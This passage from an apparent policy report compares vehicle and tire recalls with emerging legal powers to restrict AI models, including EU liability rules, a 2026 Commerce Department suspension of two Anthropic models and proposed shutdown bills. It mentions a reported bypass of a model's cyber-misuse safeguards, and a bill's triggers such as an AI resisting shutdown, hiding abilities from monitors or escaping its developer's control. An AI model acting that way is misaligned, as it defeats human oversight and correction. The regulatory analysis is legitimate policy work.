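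Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling settled. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes it as extending to chatbots the reasoning that courts had used for the design of social media platforms. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the product question remained open. The more cautious reading is safer because Conway was deciding only whether the claims could go forward, she refused permission for an early appeal, and the parties settled before anyone had to prove a defect.

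Her distinction between design and content will also be hard to apply. The lack of an age check is clearly a design choice. But a model's words come from its training, so a plaintiff can call almost any harmful reply a design defect, and the company can call the same reply speech. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* argues that the First Amendment protects chatbot output. If courts agreed, most injury claims would fail. Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that early stage that the output was speech.

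OpenAI still disputes that ChatGPT is a product. It has told a Florida federal court that ChatGPT can't be considered one, "much less a defective one", in the words of Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. In the combined California cases, the company called ChatGPT a "software based service", the National Law Review reported in May 2026. Families were still fighting those cases in December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*. Whether ChatGPT is a product matters less to the eight state suits over deceptive advertising. Bernard and Hendrix note that many of the states' claims resemble those Meta settled in August.

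Congress could settle by statute whether AI systems are products or services. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define them as products and create a federal right to sue their developers over unsafe design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product, or an unreasonably dangerous defect. A plaintiff would still have to show what a reasonably safe chatbot would have done.

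A win for the families would not in itself make a chatbot subject to recall, because a jury can award damages without creating a duty to warn other users. In *Wheels*, the court treated defect notices as a preventive measure, separate from the rules on compensation. A regulator can therefore find a defect without proving who caused a particular injury.

### The European Union's new liability rules

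The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, including AI systems, whether they run on a person's own device or on a remote server. It applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. Earlier products fall under the 1985 directive, which was written with physical goods in mind and left unclear whether software counted as a product.

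Under the new directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, the needs of the people the product is meant for, and any ability it has to keep learning after release. They must also consider any recall of the product, which could make companies hesitate to announce one, since an injured user could cite it in court.

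Several of the rules suit AI models:

- A maker remains liable for defects that arise from updates under its control, or from its failure to supply updates needed for safety.
- Compensation covers medically recognized psychological harm as well as physical injury.
- A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses, though the company can try to rebut this.
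- A product isn't defective merely because the company later released a better one.

The last rule means that a plaintiff can't prove a defect just by showing that the next model version was safer. But in a 2015 case about pacemakers and implantable defibrillators, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that if a group of devices has a potential defect, a court may treat each of them as defective without proof that the individual device was faulty. A similar argument could help someone harmed by a model version with a known dangerous tendency.

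The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so someone who pays a tax penalty after following a chatbot's advice would have to seek compensation under another law. It also compensates people only after an injury and doesn't give regulators the power to order a recall.

### Who answers for a modified model

A deployer can change a model's behavior with a few sentences of instructions or by retraining it on new examples (fine-tuning). Under the EU directive, a business that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then puts it on the market, takes on a manufacturer's liability. Unless product safety rules set another threshold, a modification is substantial if it both creates or increases a hazard and changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's risk assessment did not foresee.

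An airline that tells a model to answer questions about luggage has probably not crossed that line, because the provider sells the model for such uses. A company that retrains an open-weight model to stop refusing dangerous requests has probably crossed it, but the company can still avoid liability for defects in parts of the product that its changes did not affect. If the provider and the deployer are both liable for the same injury, the injured person can claim the full amount from either, and the two companies can then dispute how to divide it.

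The AI LEAD Act would similarly treat a deployer as a developer if it substantially changed or intentionally misused the system. Under the general American rule for components, the maker of a part is liable if the part itself was defective, or if the maker helped fit it into the finished product and this made the product defective. A model provider that helps a customer build a companion bot could therefore be liable if the way they combined the model with the rest of the app made the bot defective.

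The EU directive exempts free and open-source software, including AI models, that developers supply outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such a model into a product it sells, it is liable for the resulting defects, even though it did not train the model. There may be nobody to sue if someone downloads the model and runs it at home.

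## Who can order a recall, from tires to AI models

If NHTSA finds a safety defect in a tire, it can order the manufacturer to recall it. No American agency has a comparable power over chatbots, although in June 2026 the Commerce Department forced two AI models offline using a law written to regulate exports. The European Union's AI Act does provide for recalls, but lawmakers have postponed many of the duties that would lead to a recall. These laws differ most in what the government must show and in whether the company can respond before it must comply.

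### How NHTSA orders a recall

NHTSA's defects office normally starts with a preliminary evaluation, for which it asks the maker for complaints, claims and production figures. If the concern holds up, the office moves to an engineering analysis, which can include its own tests. It may then ask the maker for a recall. If the maker refuses, NHTSA can begin a formal procedure:

1. The agency publishes an initial decision that a safety defect exists, with the information behind it.
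2. The maker and anyone else with an interest can respond, in writing or at a public meeting. The law requires this step, as NHTSA (2026) noted in an initial decision that April.
3. The head of the agency makes a final decision. If it confirms the defect, the agency must order the maker to notify owners and provide a remedy.
4. If the maker does not comply, the government can sue it in federal court. The maker can also sue to challenge the order.

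In a recall case, the judge decides afresh whether the product has a safety defect, whereas courts reviewing an agency's decision often ask only whether it was reasonable. The government has to prove that a defect more likely than not exists, so NHTSA's final decision is closer to a formal accusation than to a verdict. While the lawsuit continues, the agency can order the maker to send owners a provisional notice that NHTSA has found a defect and that the maker disputes it. Free repairs generally don't begin until the judgment.

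A maker that fights a recall order and loses also risks a fine. In 2000, Congress set the maximum fine for a related series of violations at $15 million, and it has since raised that to more than $100 million.

### Why nearly all recalls are voluntary in name

Companies began 997 vehicle and equipment recalls in the United States in 2025. According to Sidley's *NHTSA Issues the First Defect Recall Order in Decades*, 88 percent of them involved no NHTSA investigation. The other 12 percent, about 120 recalls, followed an investigation, but NHTSA ordered none of them.

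Calling these recalls "voluntary" is misleading, because a maker that learns of a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days and recall the product, whether or not the agency has asked it to. The company can choose only whether to admit the defect now or dispute it later.

The maker and NHTSA usually both have good reasons to avoid a dispute over a recall. A maker that agrees early can help decide which products the recall covers, and it avoids a published government finding that injured customers' lawyers could quote. NHTSA avoids having to prove its case in court, where it lost over the X-cars. The law firm Sidley notes that even when NHTSA has published an initial decision, the dispute has typically ended in a voluntary recall or another settlement, as it did with Firestone in 1978.

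Negotiating a recall is quicker than going to trial, but the agreed recall can be too narrow. The first Firestone agreement, for example, gave nothing to owners of later Firestone 500s. Negotiation also depends on the threat of a recall order, which has little force against a company with no business in the country.

### The air bag inflator order of April 2026

On April 29, 2026, NHTSA issued its first defect recall order in decades. It concerned air bag inflators marked "DTN60DB", apparently made in China by Jilin Province Detiannuo Safety Technology (DTN). The inflators, metal canisters that produce the gas to fill an air bag, exploded and threw metal fragments at the driver.

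NHTSA's *Final Decision That Certain Frontal Driver Air Bag Inflators Contain a Safety Defect* lists 12 ruptures between May 2023 and February 2026, all in Chevrolet Malibus or Hyundai Sonatas. Ten drivers died and two were severely injured. In at least ten of the cars, the inflator was a replacement installed after an earlier crash had set off the original air bag.

NHTSA received the first complaint in June 2023 but did not open a formal investigation until October 2025. It then skipped the preliminary evaluation and went straight to an engineering analysis. Four more drivers died after the investigation opened. The agency published its initial decision on April 2, allowed 15 days for comments and issued the order 27 days after the initial decision.

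DTN argued that nobody could prove the inflators had caused the deaths, since bad installation or another faulty part might have been to blame. NHTSA replied that police and autopsy reports tied the injuries directly to the ruptured inflators, and that DTN had offered no evidence of another cause. DTN also argued that the inflators were probably counterfeits. NHTSA said DTN had offered no evidence for this either, and that it did not matter, because the legal test is whether a product has a defect, not whether it is genuine.

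NHTSA also wrote that every one of these inflators known to have been in a crash had ruptured. The true failure rate may be lower than 100 percent, because nobody would have had a reason to look for the marking on an inflator that worked. The agency could not estimate how many had entered the country. It didn't need a failure rate, though, because an inflator that kills the driver has plainly failed. For the legal test of unreasonable risk, NHTSA relied on *Pitman Arms*, the 1977 ruling about Cadillac steering parts.

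Negotiation failed because neither DTN nor the importers had much to lose by refusing to cooperate. DTN denied making the inflators and said it had never sold any directly to the US market, apart from some to a law firm. It answered NHTSA's first request for information but not the second. The importers were unknown and had probably broken the law, so they had no reason to come forward. NHTSA addressed the order to every manufacturer of the inflators, and "manufacturer" legally includes importers.

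The order's immediate effect was to ban anyone from selling or importing the inflators, so in practice it is mostly a withdrawal. It may lead to very few actual recalls. In *What to Know*, a page for the public, NHTSA says a traditional recall is unlikely because the agency has no list of the affected cars. A regulator would have the same trouble with an open-weight model from a foreign developer.

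An established manufacturer can make the procedure much slower. In 2024 NHTSA issued a supplemental initial decision on inflators made by ARC Automotive and Delphi, partly to explain its reasoning in more detail and partly to make sure it included every company that a recall order would affect. The decision was more than 21,000 words long, about seven times the length of either DTN decision. Sidley described the case as still pending after the DTN order.

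### Recall powers in the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, national market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems, such as a program that screens job applicants. These authorities also police products like toys and machinery. The European Commission, through its AI Office, supervises the general-purpose models inside AI systems, as well as systems that a company builds on its own model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT.

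Under Article 20 of the EU AI Act, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. If the system also poses a risk, the provider must investigate the cause and inform the authorities. This resembles an American carmaker's duty to recall a defective car without waiting for an order, except that a breach of the rules is enough to trigger the provider's duty, even if the system has not failed.

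Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, an authority that has sufficient reason to think a system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights evaluates whether it complies with the Act. If it doesn't, the authority tells the company to fix, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company does too little, the authority can itself restrict, withdraw or recall the system. Other member states and the Commission normally have three months to object, and the Commission settles any dispute. Under Article 82, the authority can also require a company to remove the risk from a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous.

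In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the main duties for high-risk systems, including Article 20, until December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Article 79, which is in a separate chapter, has applied since August 2026, but an authority can do little with it until the company's duties take effect. For now, it is useful mainly against practices that the Act already bans, such as AI that manipulates people into harming themselves.

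The postponement did not affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which it has been able to enforce since August 2026. Article 93 allows it to request three kinds of measure from a provider:

- steps to comply with the provider's duties under the Act
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU
- restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model

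The Commission spokesman who spoke in September of recalling AI models was closely following the article's third item. Oddly, the article sets a specific test for requiring a provider to reduce a risk but none for a recall, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably expect stronger evidence for the more drastic step, but the text doesn't require it.

A provider that ignores a request under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and the Commission can make the provider's promises to reduce systemic risk legally binding. The EU has put into law the kind of bargaining that NHTSA does informally. But models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with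 the Act.

Under both routes, the authority has to state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond beforehand, though it can skip the wait in an emergency. A European company that still disagrees has to go to court to overturn the measure, whereas in the United States NHTSA has to prove a contested defect to a judge. The European arrangement should make orders quicker to obtain, but it also makes mistaken ones harder to overturn.

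Businesses that use high-risk AI systems also have duties in a recall. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, explains that they must suspend a system if it breaks the rules or poses a risk, and must keep its automatic logs for at least six months. He argues that the Act generally places responsibility on whoever has control. It relaxes some duties for developers that release a model's weights freely, because they can no longer control how people use it. That is fair to the developer, but a regulator must then pursue each business that has put the model into a product.

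### The Commerce Department's directive of June 2026

The most dramatic American action against an AI model did not rely on product safety law. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, and shut off both three days later. The two shared an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners working on cyber defense.

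The government had not told Anthropic to do exactly that. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of June 12 required a license before Anthropic could give any foreign national access to the models, anywhere in the world. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. The rule covered foreign nationals inside the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff, but not permanent residents.

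The letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, and Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models Looks Increasingly Shaky* reports that Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone, including Americans, though the letter gave no reason to keep the models from them.

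**The legal basis**

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has often sent such letters to makers of computer chips and chipmaking equipment with customers in China. Using one to restrict every foreigner's access to an AI model was new.

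The rule that the letter cited fits poorly, because it concerns military-intelligence uses by people from a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, while the letter applied equally to civilians from other countries, such as Britain. Lutnick also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

Lawyers disagreed about whether using a chatbot counts as an export. Sending a model's weights abroad probably would, but someone who types a question and reads the answer never receives the weights. Commerce's earlier rules also treated cloud computing as a service outside these export controls. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a chatbot exchange as releasing the technology, but suggests that Commerce could reply by pointing to distillation, in which someone trains a new model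 on another model's answers and so copies some of its abilities.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) was more sympathetic to the government's legal position. He thought Commerce had a plausible argument that some answers, such as those that would help an attacker, were themselves controlled technology, but he doubted that this could justify blocking all foreign use unless Anthropic's filters were inadequate. He also noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers did not think existing law covered it. A company sued over the directive on June 23, a week before the government lifted it.

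**The evidence**

The directive came after researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House. Lutnick's letter did not describe the concern.

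Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. The company argued that other public models could do the same things and that no tester had found a general way past the safeguards. It also said it had received no report of the weakness leading to harm.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave a very different account. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said the weakness could help someone operate a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or take the model down. An official told Axios that the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

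Anthropic later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report and says that several less capable ones matched Fable 5. That is the most specific evidence either side made public, but it comes from the company that wanted its product back. The government had access to the models and could have published its own comparison.

**How it ended**

Anthropic trained a new filter, and on June 26 the government let a limited group of American organizations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick credited the company in his letter with addressing the risks. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

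The new filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but it also blocks more harmless programming requests. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing center judged both the old and new safeguards extremely strong. If so, it is unclear why the old safeguards justified an emergency shutdown.

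The government kept some leverage when it lifted the restrictions. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for future models. Lutnick said he could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

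### Was the directive justified?

The best argument for the directive is that a serious cyberattack can't be undone, so the government should act before there are victims. Officials had a report from a company that knew the technology and had invested in Anthropic. They say they first asked for a voluntary pause. Congress hadn't passed a law designed for this purpose, so they used an existing one that let them act immediately. Anthropic added a new safeguard in under three weeks.

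But a shutdown can also weaken security. CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, argues that this one hurt cyber defenders, including those in allied countries who were using the models to find weaknesses in their own systems. The French politician Bruno Retailleau warned that a country dependent on foreign technology "can be unplugged overnight". Because the government did not restrict other models with similar abilities, some suspected it was singling out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had blacklisted earlier in the year.

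Anthropic's broader objection was to the standard. The company said that if one narrow weakness were enough to take a model off the market, no developer could release anything, because people can probably find some way around every model's safeguards. This is convincing up to a point, since NHTSA doesn't recall a tire because one has failed, and must show an unreasonable risk. But neither Lutnick's letter nor the law behind it said how serious a weakness had to be.

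| | Firestone 500, 1978 | Air bag inflators, 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | More than 6,000 consumer reports, and return rates compared with those of other makers | 12 ruptures, supported by police and autopsy reports | One company's research, whose importance Anthropic disputed |
| Deaths when the government acted | 29 alleged | 10 | None reported |
| Company's chance to respond | Hearing about a month after the initial finding | 15 days for written comments | No hearing; officials say they first asked for a pause |
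| Published reasons | Public announcement of the finding and main figures | 12-page decision that answered the maker's objections | None; journalists obtained the letter |
| Time before the company had to act | Months of negotiation, with no final order | Five business days to file a recall report | Less than 90 minutes |

The government had less evidence against Fable 5 than against Firestone's tires, but this difference is the easiest to defend, because the tires had been failing for years and Fable 5 was three days old. The other differences are harder to excuse. DTN ignored a request for information and denied that the inflators were its own, yet it got a public explanation and a chance to object. Anthropic got neither, although it was an American company the government could easily reach. If there was no time for a hearing before the shutdown, the department could have held one the following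 week, in private if the details were dangerous.

In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick for most of the missing information, including the technical evaluations, the factual basis for the claimed military-intelligence risk, and the conditions for restoring access. They also asked whether other models had the same ability and whether the department had tested them all against the same standard. NHTSA similarly compares a tire's failure rate with those of competing tires.

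### Privacy and consumer protection orders

Regulators have also stopped AI products because of how companies handled data. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. The authority issued a similar order against ChatGPT the next month. A chatbot can't answer people without processing what they write, so OpenAI blocked users in Italy. ChatGPT returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI added an age check and clearer information about its use of data.

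These orders take effect quickly and don't require proof that anyone has been injured. But the authority has to find a problem with personal data, and that problem may have little to do with the real danger. In January 2025 the Italian authority acted against the chatbot service of the Chinese company DeepSeek, but its action did not affect downloaded copies of the company's open-weight model.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has used settlements to make companies delete models. In 2021 the photo app company Everalbum agreed to delete facial recognition models built with customers' pictures. The next year, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete algorithms developed with children's data. The FTC objected to how the companies had obtained or used the data, so it did not have to show that the models gave bad results. It would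 not have this reason to demand the deletion of a chatbot trained on lawfully obtained text, even if the chatbot were far more dangerous, though it could still act if the company misled people about the chatbot's safety.

### Voluntary commitments and bills in Congress

The White House has mostly relied on agreements with AI companies. An executive order of June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary system for developers to give the government early access to their most powerful models. Later that month, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not "optimal". The government had just shut down a competitor's models, so OpenAI probably felt some pressure to agree.

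In September, companies and President Trump signed a further set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the administration has since given leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. An auditor may find that a model is dangerous, but the accord does not create a legal power to recall it. By contrast, a carmaker that agrees to a voluntary recall knows that NHTSA can begin a formal case if it refuses.

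Several bills would create such a power for AI. Representative Ted Lieu's proposal is the most detailed about emergency shutdowns. Under Lieu (2026), in *AI Kill Switch Act*, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to restrict or shut down a model after deciding that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- the model resists a lawful instruction to shut down
- it hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
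- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss of control
- its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage

The company would have to obey at once and tell its users about the order where practicable. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and if the Secretary did not reply within five days, the request would be denied. It could also take the case to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The penalty for disobeying an order could reach $20 million a day. The bill would cover only companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop.

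Lieu's bill would give Anthropic a clearer route of appeal than it had in June, but it would still let the government act first and hear the company afterward. It would also require an incident to have already happened, so a newly discovered weakness might not be enough. The bill doesn't make clear whether ten separate deaths from the same fault would count together. If they did, a chatbot that harmed people one at a time, as the Firestone 500 did, could qualify.

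Anthropic has repeatedly called for legislation. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published two days before the directive, argued that the government should have legal authority to block models that pose catastrophic risks. The company's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would make blocking them difficult. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that a model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk. No other agency could suspend a model. The expected harm would have to exceed $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths and serious injuries, and it would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

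Safety advocates objected that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop than the FRONTIER Act would, a bill Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. They also criticized the draft for letting outside evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, warned that evaluators would compete to offer the easiest checks at the lowest price. Anthropic said a part that would override some state AI laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

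After June, Anthropic had an understandable reason to want a judge involved, and NHTSA also has to win in court if a manufacturer refuses to comply. The larger problem with the draft is its threshold, which is similar to California's and would also miss a product that kills people one at a time. NHTSA can order a recall of such a product without showing that a disaster is imminent. The draft keeps state child-safety laws in place, so states could still act against some chatbots that harm children.

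The other proposals have changed quickly. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would have let the federal government block unsafe models and placed a legal duty of care on AI companies, but would also have overridden state laws. Negotiations had stalled by the end of that month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

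In early December, members of Congress put forward a draft of the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues report that each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department to oversee testing and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest, by requiring developers of advanced models to get approval before release. The United States takes the opposite approach to cars and tires. American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards and can start selling them without government approval, which is a large part of why NHTSA relies so heavily on recalls.

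## What a recall does when the product is software

The recall law that covered the Firestone 500 also covers driving software, even though its makers can change it remotely. Since 2023, Tesla, Cruise and Waymo have recalled software that steers cars. They could send fixes much faster than Firestone could replace tires, but several fixes did not solve the problem.

### Tesla's driver-assistance recalls

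According to Digital Dealer, Tesla recalled more than 360,000 cars in February 2023 because a version of its "full self-driving" software might increase the risk of a crash. A much larger recall that December concerned Autosteer, which helps steer while the driver supervises. NHTSA had opened an investigation in August 2021 into eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas using Autosteer. It later identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part.

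Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) covers 2,031,220 cars, some made as early as 2012. It describes the defect as controls that might not be enough to stop drivers from misusing the system. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis, but after seven weeks of meetings it accepted a recall to settle the matter, much as Firestone had. Tesla found only nine warranty claims that might be related, whereas records of this kind had done the most to expose the Firestone 500.

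The update made warnings more prominent, added checks on the driver's attention and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy is adequate. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) lists 20 crashes after the update and concerns from the agency's preliminary tests. Part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse that part. Tesla had sent out other updates that seemed to address the same concerns, and NHTSA wanted to know why they were not part of the recall.

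Twenty crashes among two million cars don't show that the fix failed, because nobody had compared the number of crashes per mile driven on Autosteer before and after it. The opt-in is a clearer weakness, because drivers who misuse the system are probably the least likely to volunteer for closer supervision.

### Cruise's single crash

On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but still hit the pedestrian. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision and tried to pull the car out of traffic, dragging the pedestrian forward. Cruise paused its driverless fleet on October 26 and recalled the software on 950 vehicles in early November. It later paid a $1.5 million penalty for failing to report the crash fully (Chapman, 2024, *NHTSA*).

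Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Checking the fix only by driving would therefore have been slow. If the update had no effect, the cars would have had to drive 30 million to 300 million miles for a 95 percent chance of at least one more such collision. Even Waymo's fleet, which NHTSA said was driving about two million miles a week in late 2025, would have needed between 15 weeks and nearly three years to cover that distance.

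Cruise said its new software would have kept the car still on October 2. That is good evidence about that crash, but weaker evidence about different crashes. The company planned to install the update on its driverless cars before they returned to service. By January 2025, when NHTSA closed its investigation, Cruise had ceased operations and none of its software was running on public roads, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025).

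### Waymo's repeated recalls

Waymo's robotaxis have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 the company released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Some cars then calculated that they were in the way of a stopped school bus and drove on while its red lights were flashing. Neither the old feature nor the new prediction method was dangerous by itself, so this kind of fault is hard to catch by testing each change separately.

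Waymo's engineers found the cause in October 2025, and the company updated every affected car between November 5 and 17. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on December 10, defines the recalled product by software release, much as NHTSA limited the 1978 recall by date of manufacture. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

But the cars kept passing school buses after the November software update. In January 2026 one stopped for a bus in Austin, Texas, and its software sent a question to a human remote assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, adds that five other vehicles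 passed the same bus. The update could not have prevented the assistant's mistake.

NHTSA opened a recall query in November 2026. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the school bus violations had come after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo says it has had no school bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026). Later changes may have worked, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone catches it.

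| Waymo recall | Fault | Vehicles | Remedy | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Drove on past stopped school buses | 3,067 | Software update, finished before the recall | More violations, then a recall query |
| May 2026 | Slowed but didn't stop for floodwater on faster roads | 3,791 | Limits on where and when the cars drive | NHTSA asked for a description of the final remedy |
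| June 2026 | Drove into freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Freeway limits, then a software update | More closed-lane incidents from October |
| November 2026 | Drove in closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving | Waymo still working on a fix |
| November 2026 | Did not stay stopped for police directing traffic | 4,488 | Software update, finished before the recall | No further incidents reported so far |

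The freeway fault is the clearest case of a remedy that failed. In April 2026, after six cars had driven into construction zones in Phoenix, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had added new precautions. On May 18, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says every driverless vehicle had new software by June 29.

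Eight more closed-lane incidents followed between October 1 and November 6 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo released another update on November 6, and three more cars entered closed lanes three days later. Nobody was hurt. California then barred Waymo's cars from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide.

A limit on use can take effect much sooner than a repair. Waymo imposed its flood restrictions, through weather controls and map changes, on the day one of its cars drove into floodwater. But NHTSA marked the flood remedy "Not Supplied" and required an amended report. The restrictions keep cars away from places where Waymo expects floods, but a car that meets an unexpected flood still has the same fault.

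### How many products get the fix

Remote updates reach far more products than traditional recalls do. In 2015 the National Transportation Safety Board put the average completion rate at about 44 percent for tire recalls and 78 percent for vehicle recalls. Waymo reached all of its cars in under two weeks because it owns them.

Tesla took longer to update cars it did not own. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that roughly 90 percent had the Autosteer update by the end of March 2024, more than three months after the recall began, leaving about 209,000 cars without it. The share reached 98 percent at the end of 2024 and 99 percent a year later. Another Tesla software recall, for a fault in detecting an unlatched hood, also reached 99 percent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026).

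These rates count cars that received the update, whether or not it worked. The completion rate was a fair measure of success for Firestone because a new tire of a sound design removes the old defect for good. For software, a regulator also has to find out whether the behavior has stopped. This is easier when the fault is narrow. Quartz (2026) reports that NHTSA closed its investigation of power steering failures in about 376,000 Teslas after a remote fix for voltage and circuit board problems. A failure to recognize every closed lane is much harder to repair.

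### Why a silent fix is not enough

When Tesla recalled its "full self-driving" software in February 2023, its chief executive, Elon Musk, called the word "recall" for a remote update "anachronistic and just flat wrong". A recall can seem like a formality when an update fixes the cars overnight.

NHTSA dealt with a similar argument in 2001, when it kept investigating Wilderness AT tires even though Ford had offered to replace them. The agency wanted a better response from owners and a remedy for other makers' vehicles. It also said that the public and Congress wanted conclusions from an agency with no financial stake in the dispute. For the same reasons, NHTSA often investigates after a maker quietly starts offering repairs, and persuades the company to conduct a true recall.

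The response rate matters less when a company can install an update without asking customers. The other reasons still apply to AI. If a provider changes only the instructions in its own chatbot, the fault may remain in a hundred deployers' products. If a company fixes a model without describing the fault, outsiders have nothing to check the fix against. NHTSA could question Tesla's remedy because Tesla had publicly reported what was wrong and what the update would do.

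Another reason to notify a chatbot's users of a recall is that they may already have acted on its replies. If a model has been giving a wrong drug dose, an update protects the next person who asks, but someone who wrote the dose down last month needs a warning. Waymo had no owners to notify, so its recalls consisted of a report and a change to the cars.

Not every correction needs a recall, though. In April 2026 NHTSA closed an investigation of a Tesla feature that lets people move their cars by phone. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports about 100 crashes, mostly at low speed, and no injuries. Electrek's *NHTSA closes Tesla Smart Summon probe after 159 incidents* reports that Tesla had sent out six updates and that there was no recall. That seems proportionate, because if companies had to issue a recall for every small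 fault, they would have a reason to delay fixes, and people would soon stop reading the notices.

### Medical devices

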